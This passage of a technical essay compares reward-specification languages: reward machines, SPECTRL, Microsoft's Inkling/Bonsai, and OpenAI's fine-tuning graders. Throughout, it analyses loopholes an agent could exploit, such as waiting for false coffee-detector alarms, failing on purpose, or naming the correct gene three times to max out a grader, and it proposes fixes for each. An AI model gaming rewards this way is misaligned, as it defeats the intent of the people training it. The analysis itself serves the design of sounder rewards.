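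The automaton for this expression has three states: no coffee, has coffee, and delivered. "Delivered" is the accepting state, and nothing leads out of it, because a history that contains a delivery will always contain one. Under the second stage, every step after the delivery therefore ends in that state. With r = 1, the agent gets 1 for the delivery and 1 more at each remaining step of the episode. If the specification also gives a single reward of 5 for the mail, an agent that delays the coffee by six steps to get the mail loses 6 and gains only 5.

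The loop search from the A-B example finds this fault because the state "delivered" has an edge back to itself with an average reward of 1 per event. A better expression is `(n|o)*c(n|c)*o`. It matches any steps without coffee or decorations, then coffee, then any steps without the office or decorations, then the office. One more step after the delivery breaks the match, so the agent gets the reward only once.

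This version compiles to four states: the two in the table, "delivered" and "failed". Neither of the last two can lead to another reward, so both can be terminal states, and the result is the hand-drawn machine. Camacho and colleagues need the same fix in temporal logic. Their formula for this task has one clause for avoiding decorations, one for getting coffee and then reaching the office, and a third only to prevent a second reward.

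Both stages can make the machine very large. For the temporal logics in the paper, the first stage is doubly exponential in the worst case. A bound of the form 2^(2^n) is 65,536 for n = 4 and more than four billion for n = 5. The second stage can produce a reward machine with as many states as the product of the automata's state counts. Ten conditions with four states each could need 4¹⁰ states, or about a million.

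Camacho and colleagues report that existing translation tools work well in practice, though their example tasks are small. The length of a specification is a poor guide to how long it takes to analyse. A team that wants quick checks would have to limit the size of the compiled machine, and that limit would exclude some short specifications for reasons that are hard to explain to users.

The compiler also rejects rewards that need unlimited counting. Researchers have proposed reward machines with counters and with a stack, which suggests that even academic users run into this limit.

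### A machine with one state

The general definition lets a single state hold a whole reward function, such as the Python code for the button task, which bypasses the language's restriction. Such a reward machine is legal, but analyzing it with a tool reveals nothing useful. Its only machine state is trivially reachable. The loop search needs a number on each edge, but the edge has a program instead. Checking whether two such machines are equivalent means checking whether two Python functions are, which is the problem the language was supposed to avoid.

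Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, make a similar objection to a 2022 design by Zhou and Li, in which the conditions on the edges and the rewards can both be arbitrary functions of the whole history. Krug and Neider point out that functions this powerful make the machine unnecessary.

Simple reward machines close this gap but restrict the rewards a task can use. A simple machine with k states and m events can give at most k × 2^m different rewards, so it can't reproduce a weighted sum of distances that vary continuously. Most of Toro Icarte and colleagues' tasks use simple machines, but their two tasks for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, include a small penalty for applying large forces to the joints. The penalty depends on the square of the agent's actions, so those tasks required the general form.

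Such penalties are routine in robotics. If the restriction's designers had to relax it for their first continuous-control experiments, robotics teams can expect to do the same on most tasks. A compromise would be to allow only weighted sums inside a state, which a tool could still bound, but the general definition doesn't require this.

### The labelling function stays in Python

The other way to get around the restriction works even for simple machines. *rm_environment.py*, a file in the library that Toro Icarte and colleagues released, connects a reward machine to a simulator. An ordinary Python function called `get_events()` returns the events that currently hold. According to the file's opening comment, each environment must implement this function.

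The library discards any reward that comes from the environment and passes on only the machine's reward, so a user can't add a separate reward in Python. But nothing limits what `get_events()` does. It could run a complete mathematics grader and return the event "correct", and a one-state simple reward machine could then give a reward of 1 for that event. Any pass-or-fail grader can be turned into a simple reward machine this way, with essentially all of its logic in `get_events()`, outside the machine.

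A second channel is `info`, a dictionary that the library passes along when it advances the machine. The environment can put anything in it, so a state that holds a full reward function can read numbers computed by other Python code.

Every environment in the library has exactly one `get_events()` function, so a reviewer knows where to start reading. This makes the function something like a marked extension point, but without an audit, because the library doesn't record what the function calls and nobody has to approve it before training.

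### A correct machine with a faulty detector

Suppose a team has thoroughly checked the coffee reward machine in the table and found that the only edge with a reward starts from "has coffee", the only way into that state is the coffee event, and no loop gives a reward. The team then installs a coffee detector that is right 99 percent of the time, both when there is coffee and when there isn't.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work out what an alarm from this detector is worth in a grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee. If the agent is equally likely to be anywhere, the detector fires correctly with probability 0.99 × 2/108 and falsely with probability 0.01 × 106/108. The share of alarms that are correct is

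1.98 / (1.98 + 1.06) ≈ 0.65.

About one alarm in three is false, because the agent is so rarely at the coffee in the first place.

An agent in training can learn to wait for false alarms, because it can see the machine's state and so knows when the detector has fired. Suppose it stands next to the office and each step carries an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm. After 100 steps on average, the machine will switch to "has coffee", and the agent can step into the office and collect its reward without having fetched any coffee.

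Discounting can favour waiting for the alarm over fetching the coffee, even if the wait is 100 steps on average, because an early alarm is worth far more than a late one. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Toro Icarte and colleagues use in their grids, the value of waiting is 0.01 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.083, the same as a certain reward about 24 steps away. If the trip to the coffee and back takes much longer than that, the agent does better by waiting. In a 12-by-9 grid, opposite corners are 19 steps apart even without walls, so a round trip can take 38.

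Systematic errors are worse. If an image classifier always mistakes a particular vending machine for the coffee machine, an agent that finds the vending machine once can keep exploiting the error.

Toro Icarte and colleagues concede that perfect event detectors are unrealistic for many real-world problems. Parac and colleagues call the assumption of perfect detectors a key limitation of most work on learning reward machines, and propose tracking a probability for each machine state. After one alarm, the software would assign about 65 percent to "has coffee" and 35 percent to "no coffee", and give the agent the expected reward. In their tests, agents trained this way on machines learned by the software did about as well as agents with hand-written machines.

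The method requires the detector's error rates, and it estimates the probability of coffee from how often coffee occurs in the environment. That estimate is wrong if the agent chooses to wait where there is no coffee. Parac and colleagues also assume that the environment signals with certainty when an attempt has ended and whether it succeeded. A human supervisor could provide that signal, for instance, but a team with such a supervisor has less need of the detector.

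### Faster learning in return

The main benefit of accepting the restriction is counterfactual experience. After each step, the training software computes what the reward and next machine state would have been if the machine had been in each of its other states, then trains the agent on all of these cases. For example, when the agent enters the office without coffee, an ordinary algorithm learns only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee. With counterfactual experience, it also learns how to reach the office, which it will need later. In the simplest algorithm, this takes two extra lines of code.

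In HalfCheetah, the robot has 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points and gets a reward of 1,000 for each completed lap, minus the penalty for force. With counterfactual experience, it averaged 9 laps by the end of training. DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous control, received the same reward and the reward machine's state but no counterfactual experience. It was still no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation.

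A second method trains a separate skill for each edge of the machine. It completed about 6 laps, because each skill is trained only to reach the next point and the robot runs past it at full speed. In a different task, the robot had to pass a row of points and reach the last one. The same method did best there, finishing in under 90 steps, while counterfactual experience was unreliable.

These comparisons probably overstate what a practitioner would gain. Someone writing Python is unlikely to reward a robot only for complete laps. Nearly everyone in Booth and colleagues' study added hints, and the natural hint here is a reward for speed towards the next point. The experiments show that structure helps an agent learn from a rare reward, but they don't compare it with the hand-tuned rewards people would otherwise write.

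The extra experience also costs computing time, especially when the agent trains on several tasks at once. The figures are average running times:

| Task | Standard algorithm | With counterfactual experience |
|---|---|---|
| Office grid, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes |
| Touching coloured balls, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours |
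| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours |

The other benefit is automatic shaping, in which software generates the hints. It works only for simple machines. In the coffee task with a discount factor of 0.9, the state "has coffee" is worth 1 and "no coffee" is worth 0.9. The software sets each state's potential to minus its value. At each step, it multiplies the new potential by 0.9, subtracts the old potential, and adds the result to the reward. An agent that remains without coffee gets an extra 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 per step, and one that has coffee gets an extra 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1. The difference gives the agent a mild incentive to fetch coffee.

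The agent also gets 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has coffee, because terminal states must have a potential of zero. This doesn't change the best strategy, though someone reading the shaped rewards might well report it as a bug. An agent that wanders forever without coffee collects the same discounted reward, 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. After it has coffee, breaking a decoration and wandering forever are each worth 1, while a delivery is worth 2.

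Automatic shaping sped up ordinary learning in the grids. It didn't help in the continuous tasks, which are closer to what practitioners work on. When the agent trained on all ten tasks with the coloured balls, shaping made every method worse.

Both benefits depend on the machine having several states. If it has only one, counterfactual experience is identical to ordinary experience because there are no other states to consider. Most robot rewards are weighted sums that need no memory, and a grader that marks a final answer needs none either, so a reward machine would provide no speed-up in either case. Counterfactual experience also requires an algorithm that can learn from actions and situations its current strategy didn't produce. PPO, which is popular in both robotics and language-model training, isn't designed for that.

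### SPECTRL

A second group arrived at a similar design from the direction of programming languages. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, present SPECTRL, which has four constructs. *Achieve* b asks the agent to reach a state where b is true. *Ensuring* b requires b to hold throughout. A semicolon puts two tasks in sequence, and *or* offers a choice between them. The coffee task takes one line:

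```
achieve (reach coffee; reach office) ensuring (avoid decorations)
```

The compiler turns the task description into a task monitor, a finite-state machine with a few added registers. These store real numbers that measure how well the agent has met each condition, and the final reward is the smallest of them. Suppose a robot has to visit two points while avoiding an obstacle and saving fuel. It scores 0.8 at the first point and 0.5 at the second (1 minus its distance from each), passes the obstacle at a distance of 0.3, and never drops below 2 units of fuel. The reward is 0.3, so the robot gains most by giving the obstacle more room. If the robot doesn't finish, the compiler's automatic shaping gives partial credit for the stages it completed.

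The graph of a task monitor has no loops except edges from a state back to itself, so an agent can't earn reward by going back and forth between two stages, as it could in the altered A-B-C-D machine. The restriction prevents that mistake without any search, but it also means SPECTRL can't express the original task, a patrol that never ends.

Like reward machines, SPECTRL lets users go outside the restricted language by defining a basic condition, such as "reach coffee", as an arbitrary function. They must also supply a second function that measures how well the condition holds, which should be positive exactly when the condition is true. By Rice's theorem, no compiler can check this for arbitrary code. If the second function is still positive slightly outside the goal, the agent will get credit for near misses.

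Jothimurugan and colleagues report success rates of at least 97 percent on their benchmark, where most tasks involve moving a point around a plane through up to five goals. Two competing methods did poorly on the longer sequences because they had no memory of which goals the agent had already visited. The plots leave out the best and worst of five runs, and on the two longest tasks one of the five runs fell short.

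### Research use and little else

SPECTRL first appeared at NeurIPS 2019, where reviewers found the work convincing but doubted that it would be extremely influential. They urged its creators to release a reference implementation, and a public version exists. Researchers have kept using the language to specify tasks, as in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021) and *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (2024). *DistSPECTRL* (2022) extends it to several agents but notes that it isn't obvious how to combine SPECTRL with common algorithms such as DDPG and PPO.

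Toro Icarte and colleagues list further uses of reward machines in planning, teams of agents and robotics, including four-legged walking and camera-guided object handling. Researchers have also developed ways to learn the machines from data, and language models can now draft them. All of this is research. The closest commercial counterpart is Inkling, a goal language for industrial engineers that also used automata to guide rewards.

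By one undated count, the repository that contains *rm_environment.py* had 28 forks (copies people make to modify or build on a project). The count excludes people who simply download the code or write their own version, so the number of users is certainly higher. But even several times as many users would amount to a research community, far fewer than a standard tool would have.

### Reading events from the state

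Krug and Neider blame the labelling function. The software interface that most researchers use returns an observation and a reward but no events, so somebody has to write a labelling function before a reward machine can run on a standard environment. Without one, a reward machine can't express even "give 1 for reaching this cell". The function must either cover every task anyone might want or be extended for each new one.

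This is a reasonable complaint, but Krug and Neider support it by describing the interface rather than surveying users. In a simulator, a labelling function is often a few comparisons that take minutes to write, which would hardly deter people who tune rewards for weeks. The lack of any speed-up for rewards without stages seems at least as good an explanation.

A symbolic reward machine replaces events with guards. A guard is a formula about the numbers in the observation, such as `5 <= x < 6 and 5 <= y < 6` for a room. The formulas use linear arithmetic, so an algorithm can always decide whether any observation satisfies a given formula. A solver can therefore check that every possible observation satisfies at least one guard, and that no observation satisfies two guards that lead to different states.

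When the guards matched the events, agents trained with symbolic machines performed identically to agents trained with ordinary ones on the same tasks and random seeds. The tests covered only the office grid, a continuous version of it, and a modified version of Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill.

Krug and Neider also show how to learn a symbolic machine from a black-box reward. The method starts with a one-state machine and compares its rewards with the real ones. Whenever they differ, it stores that run and uses a solver to find the smallest machine that agrees with all the stored runs. In the continuous office, the edges of a learned guard were off by less than 0.003 of a cell. A team that writes its rewards in Python could use this method to get a readable description of them without changing languages. But after any limited amount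 of training, the description covers only what the agent has tried, so it could easily omit a rare loophole.

For tasks like the office, guards cut leakage to almost nothing, because the formulas replace the whole of `get_events()`. They also expose information that events leave out. Given the positions of two rooms and the agent's maximum speed, a tool can calculate a minimum travel time between them. The loop search lacked such times when it had to compare the A-B loop with the full tour.

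Guards don't let the language express the weighted sums used in robotics, because each edge still gives a fixed number. They also don't help much with cameras, because no one could write a usable linear formula over thousands of pixels that means "there is coffee here". Someone still has to train a classifier and add its output to the observation. A solver can easily handle a guard like `coffee_score > 0.9`, but the classifier that produces the score is as hard to analyse as it was inside `get_events()`.

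## Inkling: a goal language sold to industrial engineers

Inkling brought the idea of compiling goals to an automaton from research into a commercial product. It was the language of Project Bonsai, a Microsoft service for training controllers for machinery. VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches Project Bonsai, an AI development platform for industrial systems* mentions robot arms, bulldozer blades and underground drills as targets. According to Microsoft's *AnyLogic and Project Bonsai help companies teach machines*, the company bought the start-up Bonsai in 2018 and launched the service on Azure, its cloud platform, in 2020.

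Microsoft aimed Bonsai at people who would never have written a reward function in Python. Microsoft's *Machine teaching* lists engineers, nurses and forklift operators among the people who could teach such a system with little knowledge of AI. The company's *Project Moab Demo Talk Track*, a script for customer demonstrations, calls Inkling a "low code, single purpose language". An engineer stated goals in Inkling, and Bonsai worked out the reward.

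### Two goals for a ball on a plate

Microsoft's standard demonstration was Moab, a small device with three motorised arms that tilt a round plate. A camera tracks a ball on the plate, and the controller has to keep the ball near the centre. At each step, the controller receives the ball's position and velocity and chooses two tilt angles.

In Microsoft's *Moab Tutorial 1*, two goals take the place of a reward function. With shorter names, and with the constants from Microsoft's *moabsim-py* filled in, they look like this:

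```
goal (s: State) {
    avoid `Fall off`: Math.Hypot(s.x, s.y) in Goal.RangeAbove(0.09)
    drive `Center`:   [s.x, s.y] in Goal.Sphere([0, 0], 0.02)
}
```

The first line gives the name `s` to the state that the simulator sends after each step.

The `avoid` line calculates the ball's distance from the plate's centre and forbids anything above 0.09 metres, which is 80 percent of the plate's 0.1125-metre radius. The agent therefore fails while the ball is still 2.25 centimetres from the edge, which leaves a margin for error.

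The `drive` line describes a disc with a 2-centimetre radius around the centre. `drive` means the agent should get the ball into the disc as soon as possible and keep it there. The names in backquotes label the curves in the training display.

Unlike the robot-arm reward, this goal has no weights to tune. Its thresholds are plain numbers, so a program can compare them with the rest of the file. In two of Microsoft's samples, each coordinate of the ball's starting position lies within 0.5 plate radii of the centre. The ball can therefore start at most 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71 radii out, inside the limit of 0.8. Another sample widens the range to 0.6, so the ball can start up to 0.6 × √2 ≈ 0.85 radii out, beyond the limit. If Bonsai drew the two coordinates independently and uniformly, about one episode in 150 would start with the ball in the forbidden zone. This error hardly matters in a demonstration,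 but a program could easily detect it.

### How Bonsai turned goals into a reward

Zhao and Campos (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*, describe the compiler. It translates each goal into temporal logic whose basic conditions are comparisons of numbers, such as "the distance is below 0.02". The language had five kinds of goal:

| Goal | What the user asks for | Logical condition |
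|---|---|---|
| `reach` | Get a value into a range | The value is in the range at some step |
| `drive` | Get it there and keep it there | At every step, the value is in the range now or will be later |
| `avoid` | Keep a value out of a range | The value is outside the range at every step |
| `minimize` | Push a value as low as possible | As for `drive`, with a range below some bound |
| `maximize` | Push a value as high as possible | As for `drive`, with a range above some bound |

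Zhao and Campos planned to add *then*, *until*, *and* and *or*. Without *then*, goals couldn't express an ordered task like the A-B-C-D patrol.

In an episode of fixed length, the logical condition for `drive` requires only that the value be in the range at the last step, because "now or later" then holds at every earlier step too. A ball that wanders for 249 steps and enters the disc on the 250th satisfies the formula, just as one that sits in the centre throughout does. The reward supplies the preference for staying, so a tool that analysed only the formula would miss most of what the user wanted.

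The compiler next turns the formula into an automaton. The ball task needs three states: outside the disc, inside the disc, and failed. The automaton switches between the first two as the ball enters and leaves the disc, and it moves permanently to "failed" if the ball goes beyond 9 centimetres. The agent earns a reward at every step that the ball is inside the disc. Rewarding the agent repeatedly was a fault in the coffee task, but it is right here because the ball should stay in the disc.

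Zhao and Campos prove that for any run that satisfies the formula, some automaton of this kind accepts it. An automaton that accepted every run would also meet that standard. Drawing conclusions about the formula from the automaton would also require a proof that the automaton rejects runs that don't satisfy the formula.

To give the agent a signal at every step, the compiler scores how well each condition holds. The score is positive when the condition is true and grows as the condition becomes safer from disturbances. For the disc, a suitable score is the radius minus the ball's distance from the centre, so a ball 5 centimetres out scores 2 − 5 = −3 and a ball 1 centimetre out scores 1. (The formula in the paper is the distance alone, which would reward the ball for staying away, so a subtraction seems to be missing.)

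When two conditions must both hold, the compiler takes the smaller score, as SPECTRL does. Between 2 and 9 centimetres from the centre, the score for `drive` is negative and the score for `avoid` is positive, so the compiler takes the score for `drive`. The safety goal therefore doesn't affect the reward until the ball crosses the line. Zhao and Campos acknowledge that one condition can mask another in this way, and they planned to try newer formulas.

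Crossing the line ends the episode, so the agent could learn to fail on purpose. Suppose the agent loses 0.3 per step while the ball is outside the disc. With 200 steps left, keeping the ball on the plate but outside the disc would lose 60, so an agent that can't yet balance the ball would do better to let it roll off. The compiler prevents this by keeping the reward for each step between −2 and 2 and subtracting 2 for every step that remains after a failure, or 400 in this case. Failing early can therefore never score better than carrying on. The designers of Bonsai's compiler had to get this comparison right only once. Most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues checked got a similar one wrong.

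Zhao and Campos worked partly by trial and error, finding that a limit of 2 worked best on most problems and that the score should rise twice as steeply inside the target as outside it. The compiler also has to sample each variable's range from the simulator and rescale the scores, because otherwise a temperature in hundreds of degrees would outweigh a distance in centimetres. The vendor, rather than the customer, was now doing the guesswork that Booth and colleagues found among practitioners.

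### Measuring the goals separately

Bonsai also used the goals to measure the trained agent, separately from the reward. For each goal, it reported how often the agent succeeded and a satisfaction rate between 0 and 100 percent. For `avoid`, the rate was the share of the episode that the agent survived, so if the ball entered the forbidden zone after 50 of 250 steps, the rate was 20 percent. For `drive`, the rate was lower the longer the ball spent outside the disc and the farther away it was.

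These figures are easier to read than a total reward, but averaging can hide a failure. Suppose the ball stays 5 centimetres from the centre for the whole episode, which puts it 3 centimetres outside the disc, and the largest distance to the disc in the data is 10 centimetres. Satisfaction is 1 − 3/10 = 70 percent for `drive` and 100 percent for `avoid`, so the overall rate is 85 percent even though the agent never brought the ball to the target. Bonsai also reported the share of steps spent in the target, which would be zero.

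### Experiments without a comparison

Zhao and Campos tried the method on five problems and report results for four:

- On the plate, the agent brought the ball into a disc with a radius of only half a centimetre.
- In a simulated tank, it learned to hold the liquid at any requested level between 5 and 95 percent without letting the tank overflow or run dry.
- In a model of a factory, it kept the cost per product below a set maximum without exceeding the available resources.
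- In a chemical reactor, it brought the concentration of a substance close to a target while keeping the temperature under control. This is harder than it sounds because the reaction produces heat.

The fifth problem was controlling a drone.

They also tested whether agents keep improving after they meet a `minimize` goal. In one test, the ball only had to come within 1.125 centimetres of the centre. The satisfaction rate reached 100 percent after 90,000 steps, and the ball's distance from the centre kept shrinking. In the reactor, the agent had to get within 0.25 of the target concentration and eventually got within 0.08.

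These results show that the generated rewards can train working controllers for several quite different problems. The experiments didn't compare these controllers with ones trained on a hand-written reward. They also involved no users, so they didn't test the claim that Inkling is easy to use.

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) provides some evidence on that question, although the study didn't use Inkling. The researchers showed videos of simple robot tasks, such as carrying a suitcase across a room, to people without AI expertise. They then asked them to specify the behaviour twice, once as a list of facts that should be true at the end and once as a table of scores.

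Most participants in the main test preferred goals to rewards. 87 percent found goals easier, and on average participants spent 45 percent less time on them. But 8 of 45 goal specifications were correct, compared with 21 of 45 reward specifications. Many participants had listed facts that were true only partway through the task, such as that the robot is holding the suitcase. When the researchers changed the videos to show which facts stopped being true, 11 of 15 goal specifications and 10 of 15 reward specifications were correct. In a further variant, the scores were equal.

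The samples are small, and the tasks left out the hardest part of writing rewards. Rani and colleagues note that the agents couldn't get stuck in loops, which rules out mistakes like those in the hunger-and-thirst task. Inkling's goals also differ from a list of final facts because `avoid` applies to the whole episode. Still, the study is a reason not to treat a goal language's popularity as evidence that people make fewer mistakes in it.

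### Writing a reward by hand

Bonsai customers didn't have to use goals, since the product had supported rewards from early on. HackerNoon's *Technology Fridays* describes a version of Bonsai built around the concepts of state, terminal (the rule for ending an episode), action and reward. The company added goals, the restricted part, later. In the usual story, the restricted language comes first and its developers gradually allow general code to meet demand.

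Users could still supply a reward function directly after Inkling added goals. Zhao and Campos discuss what a user sees after doing so. According to a Microsoft tutorial on ordering stock, users could set their own time-based rule for ending an episode in Bonsai's training code. Microsoft's *Reinforcement learning for neuron-connected robots* describes a project that used Bonsai with a reward function to control robots connected to living neurons.

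Bonsai customers wrote their training code, including these functions, in Inkling rather than Python. Microsoft's two samples for the ball include Inkling functions, but these prepare data rather than compute rewards. One subtracts the ball's position from a target position, and another converts degrees to a scale from −1 to 1. The goals in both samples use the simulator's own values, so the functions affect the agent's observations or actions but not what counts as success.

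A customer who replaced the goals with a reward function gave up much of what the compiler provided. The customer had to supply the hints that help an agent learn, as well as termination rules that gave it no incentive to fail. Zhao and Campos explain that the customer also lost the separate measures and was left with only the reward. A reward of, say, −35 means little to someone who doesn't know the typical and best values for that problem. With goals, the same person could see whether the agent had missed the target, by how much, and which goal was responsible.

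General-purpose code could also affect the goal without a custom reward, because goals can use any value that the simulator provides. Moab's simulator, for example, is written in Python. A goal to minimise the cost per product takes one line of Inkling, but the simulator has to calculate the cost, and that calculation can be as complicated as its programmer likes. The labelling function of a reward machine lets in general-purpose code in the same way.

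No known source records how often customers wrote their own rewards. In *Moab Ball Balance Sample Bonsai Brain*, Alexander filled in a project template for the ball task and put the two goals in the column headed "Reward". This suggests how Microsoft wanted customers to work, but it is a sample, not a customer's project.

### Engineers with specialists beside them

Even if most customers did use goals, Inkling might not be the only reason, because customers had help from specialists. Microsoft's *Bonsai Learning Modules*, a course for partner companies, describes a typical customer project as lasting six months. The course trained applied AI engineers and technical programme managers to support customers. Alexander's template marks the data scientist as optional but has places for a simulation expert, a deployment expert and an applied AI engineer from Microsoft.

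The course also warns that a first attempt is unlikely to work, however long the team has planned it. Goals may have reduced the number of attempts, but customers still had to revise how they trained the agent. Because training required a realistic simulation, a project might need a programmer even if nobody wrote a reward function.

### The closure in 2023

Microsoft shut Bonsai down in 2023. Greener's *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects* reports the closure while covering Project AirSim, a related simulation service that Microsoft planned to end by December 15 that year. In its statement about AirSim, Microsoft said it was proud of the work and would keep investing in Azure and other AI projects, but it gave no reason for closing Bonsai. OnMSFT attributes both closures to a shift towards Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. This is plausible, but it is the outlet's own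 explanation.

Bonsai might well have closed even if every customer had liked Inkling, so its closure does not show that engineers tried a restricted language and rejected it. Microsoft was also withdrawing reinforcement learning products that used Python, and *Azure Machine Learning Reinforcement Learning preview will be retired on 30 June* (2022) announced the end of one the year before. Bonsai also depended on simulators, cloud computing and long projects with specialist support, any of which could have made it unprofitable.

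For the same reason, three years on the market don't show that customers liked the language. The most useful evidence would be how many projects started with goals and ended with a custom reward, and why they switched. If anyone has that data, it is probably Microsoft.

The closure better illustrates the risk of depending on one vendor. When Microsoft retired the Python package, it directed users to a replacement built on Ray, an open-source library. A team would have had to change the code around its reward function, but the function itself was still valid Python. Other tools could use it, such as *Plato*, a Python toolkit for training agents on Azure with Ray. Two lines of Inkling, by contrast, were useful only with Bonsai's compiler. OpenAI's hosted graders created a similar dependence, which became a problem when OpenAI withdrew them.

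Bonsai's customers could at least keep the controllers they had trained, because Bonsai exported them as containers, which are packaged programs that run outside the service. But a factory that later changed its equipment would have had to specify and train the controller again with different software.

In principle, someone else could rebuild the compiler, since Zhao and Campos published the algorithm and its constants. But a competitor might have hesitated because Zhao, Campos and colleagues had applied for a patent on a method for translating such goals into a reward (*Training Reinforcement Machine Learning Systems*, 2021). An open-source compiler with a permissive licence would have protected customers much better than the published description did.

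### Users who had no use for Python

Bonsai's intended customers also differed from the people who write most reward functions. In a passage quoted in Curated SQL's *The Architecture of Project Bansai*, Tsuyoshi Matsuzaki explains that data scientists combine tools such as Ray and customise them in Python, while Bonsai was for specialists in operations and engineering. Microsoft gave data scientists a separate service, where they began by writing their own training script, according to a Microsoft introduction based on a Minecraft maze.

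For an engineer who doesn't program, the realistic alternative to Inkling was often the controller already in use. Alexander's plan for the ball task therefore compares the trained agent with a PID controller, a standard device that corrects errors using a short formula. Such an engineer gains a lot from Inkling's five kinds of goal and gives up little by not using Python, which was never a practical option.

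Having two services probably also made it easier to keep Inkling small, since Microsoft could send anyone who wanted general-purpose code to the Python service. This may be a good way to protect a restricted language, but it lets the most demanding users leave. Those users include the practitioners who tune robot rewards and write graders for language models, and Bonsai provides almost no evidence about what would persuade them to give up Python.

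## OpenAI's graders: fixed checks with a Python option

Microsoft had separate services for engineers who wanted goals and data scientists who wanted Python, while OpenAI served both groups in one. Its reinforcement fine-tuning service trained a customer's own version of an OpenAI reasoning model, and the customer could write the reward as a few fixed checks, a Python function, or a mixture of the two.

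According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer uploads prompts and a grader. The service then samples several answers to each prompt and trains the model on the grader's scores. This runs on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI can refuse any grader that breaks its rules. Nobody has that power over a team that runs verifiers or verl on its own machines.

### Fixed checks and a formula

Customers write graders in JSON, a text format that stores data but has no instructions to run. OpenAI's *Graders* describes five types:

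| Type | What it does |
|---|---|
| String check | Tests whether one text equals, differs from or contains another, and returns 0 or 1 |
| Text similarity | Measures how close two texts are with a standard metric, from 0 to 1 |
| Multigrader | Combines the scores of other graders in a formula |
| Score model | Prompts another language model for a score |
| Python | Runs a function that the customer wrote |

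The core of OpenAI's graders consists of string checks, text similarity and multigraders. The Python grader lets users go beyond these fixed checks with general-purpose code. The score model also goes beyond them, because no tool can work out from a prompt how a language model will score every answer.

A multigrader's formula can use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers and eight functions: `min`, `max`, `abs`, `floor`, `ceil`, `exp`, `sqrt` and `log`. It has no loops, comparisons or "if", and a multigrader can't contain another multigrader.

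These limits restrict formulas less than they seem to. String checks return 0 or 1, so multiplying two of them means "and", `max` means "or", and 1 − x means "not". Formulas can also apply thresholds. For example, `floor(s + 0.1)` is 1 when a similarity score s is at least 0.9, and 0 otherwise. The ban on nesting barely matters, because a customer can write the inner formula in brackets inside the outer one. The serious limitation is that formulas can't loop. A formula can check the first tool call or the third, but it can't go through however many calls the model made.

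OpenAI's first public demonstration shows both the reach of the core and the value of being able to analyse it. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, a video from December 2024, a model reads a patient's symptoms and lists the genes that might be responsible, with the likeliest first. The grader gives 1 if the correct gene comes first, about 0.7 if it comes second, and less further down. The later documentation has no ranking check, but three string checks can imitate one for the top three places:

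`first + 0.7 * second + 0.5 * third`

This formula has a loophole. Trying all eight combinations of results from the three checks shows that a model gets the highest score, 2.2, by naming the correct gene three times. Even if the service capped scores at 1, a list with the correct gene in second and third place would score as well as one with it in first. Replacing the sum with `max(first, 0.7 * second, 0.5 * third)` closes the loophole.

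Ten string checks have 1,024 combinations of results, which a computer can easily enumerate. For similarity scores, interval analysis can bound the result. OpenAI does this by hand for a grader that averages a fuzzy match on a name with an exact match on an email address. An answer with the wrong email scores between 0 and 0.5, and one with the right email scores between 0.5 and 1.

### When 1 is not 1.0

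OpenAI's example for models that learn to call tools uses two string checks, each counting for half the score. One compares the tool's name, and the other compares the arguments, which arrive as a single piece of text. The condensed version below uses a drug dose in place of OpenAI's chemistry data. Double braces mark values that the service fills in from the model's answer (`sample`) or the customer's data (`item`).

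```json
{
  "type": "multi",
  "graders": {
    "tool": {
      "type": "string_check", "operation": "eq",
      "input": "{{sample.output_tools[0].function.name}}",
      "reference": "set_dose"
    },
    "args": {
      "type": "string_check", "operation": "eq",
      "input": "{{sample.output_tools[0].function.arguments}}",
      "reference": "{{item.args}}"
    }
  },
  "calculate_output": "0.5 * tool + 0.5 * args"
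}
```

Suppose the customer's data contains `{"dose": 1.0}` and the model sends `{"dose": 1}`. The model has picked the right tool and dose, but the texts differ, so `args` is 0 and the score is 0.5 instead of 1. A missing space after the colon would have the same effect. OpenAI warns that this check can give too little credit in such cases.

Listing the four combinations shows a second problem:

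| Tool | Arguments | `0.5 * tool + 0.5 * args` | `tool * (0.5 + 0.5 * args)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same text | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Different text | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Same text | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong | Different text | 0 | 0 |

With OpenAI's formula, a correct call that writes the number differently scores the same as a call to the wrong tool. The formula in the last column uses only the core and gives the two calls different scores, but the correct call still loses half its score.

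The customer can repair that, also within the core, by storing both spellings, adding a string check for the second, and using the larger of the two results. This works for a single number, or for a US state that the model may abbreviate. But each check compares the whole text, so the alternatives multiply. Three arguments with two spellings each make eight texts, or 8 × 6 = 48 if the model can list the arguments in any order.

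OpenAI suggests a text similarity check instead, which is also in the core but works badly for numbers. The `fuzzy_match` option uses a library called RapidFuzz, whose basic ratio is 1 − d/n, where d is the number of characters deleted or inserted to turn one text into the other and n is their combined length. Turning `{"dose": 1.0}` into `{"dose": 1}` takes two deletions, so the ratio is 1 − 2/24 ≈ 0.917. Turning it into `{"dose": 9.0}` takes one deletion and one insertion, so the ratio is 1 − 2/26 ≈ 0.923. Nine times the correct dose therefore scores slightly higher than the correct dose written without its decimal point, and any threshold that accepts `{"dose": 1}` also accepts `{"dose": 9.0}`.

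In Python, the repair takes a few lines:

```python
import json

def grade(sample, item):
    call = sample["output_tools"][0]["function"]
    same = json.loads(call["arguments"]) == json.loads(item["args"])
    return 1.0 if same else 0.0
```

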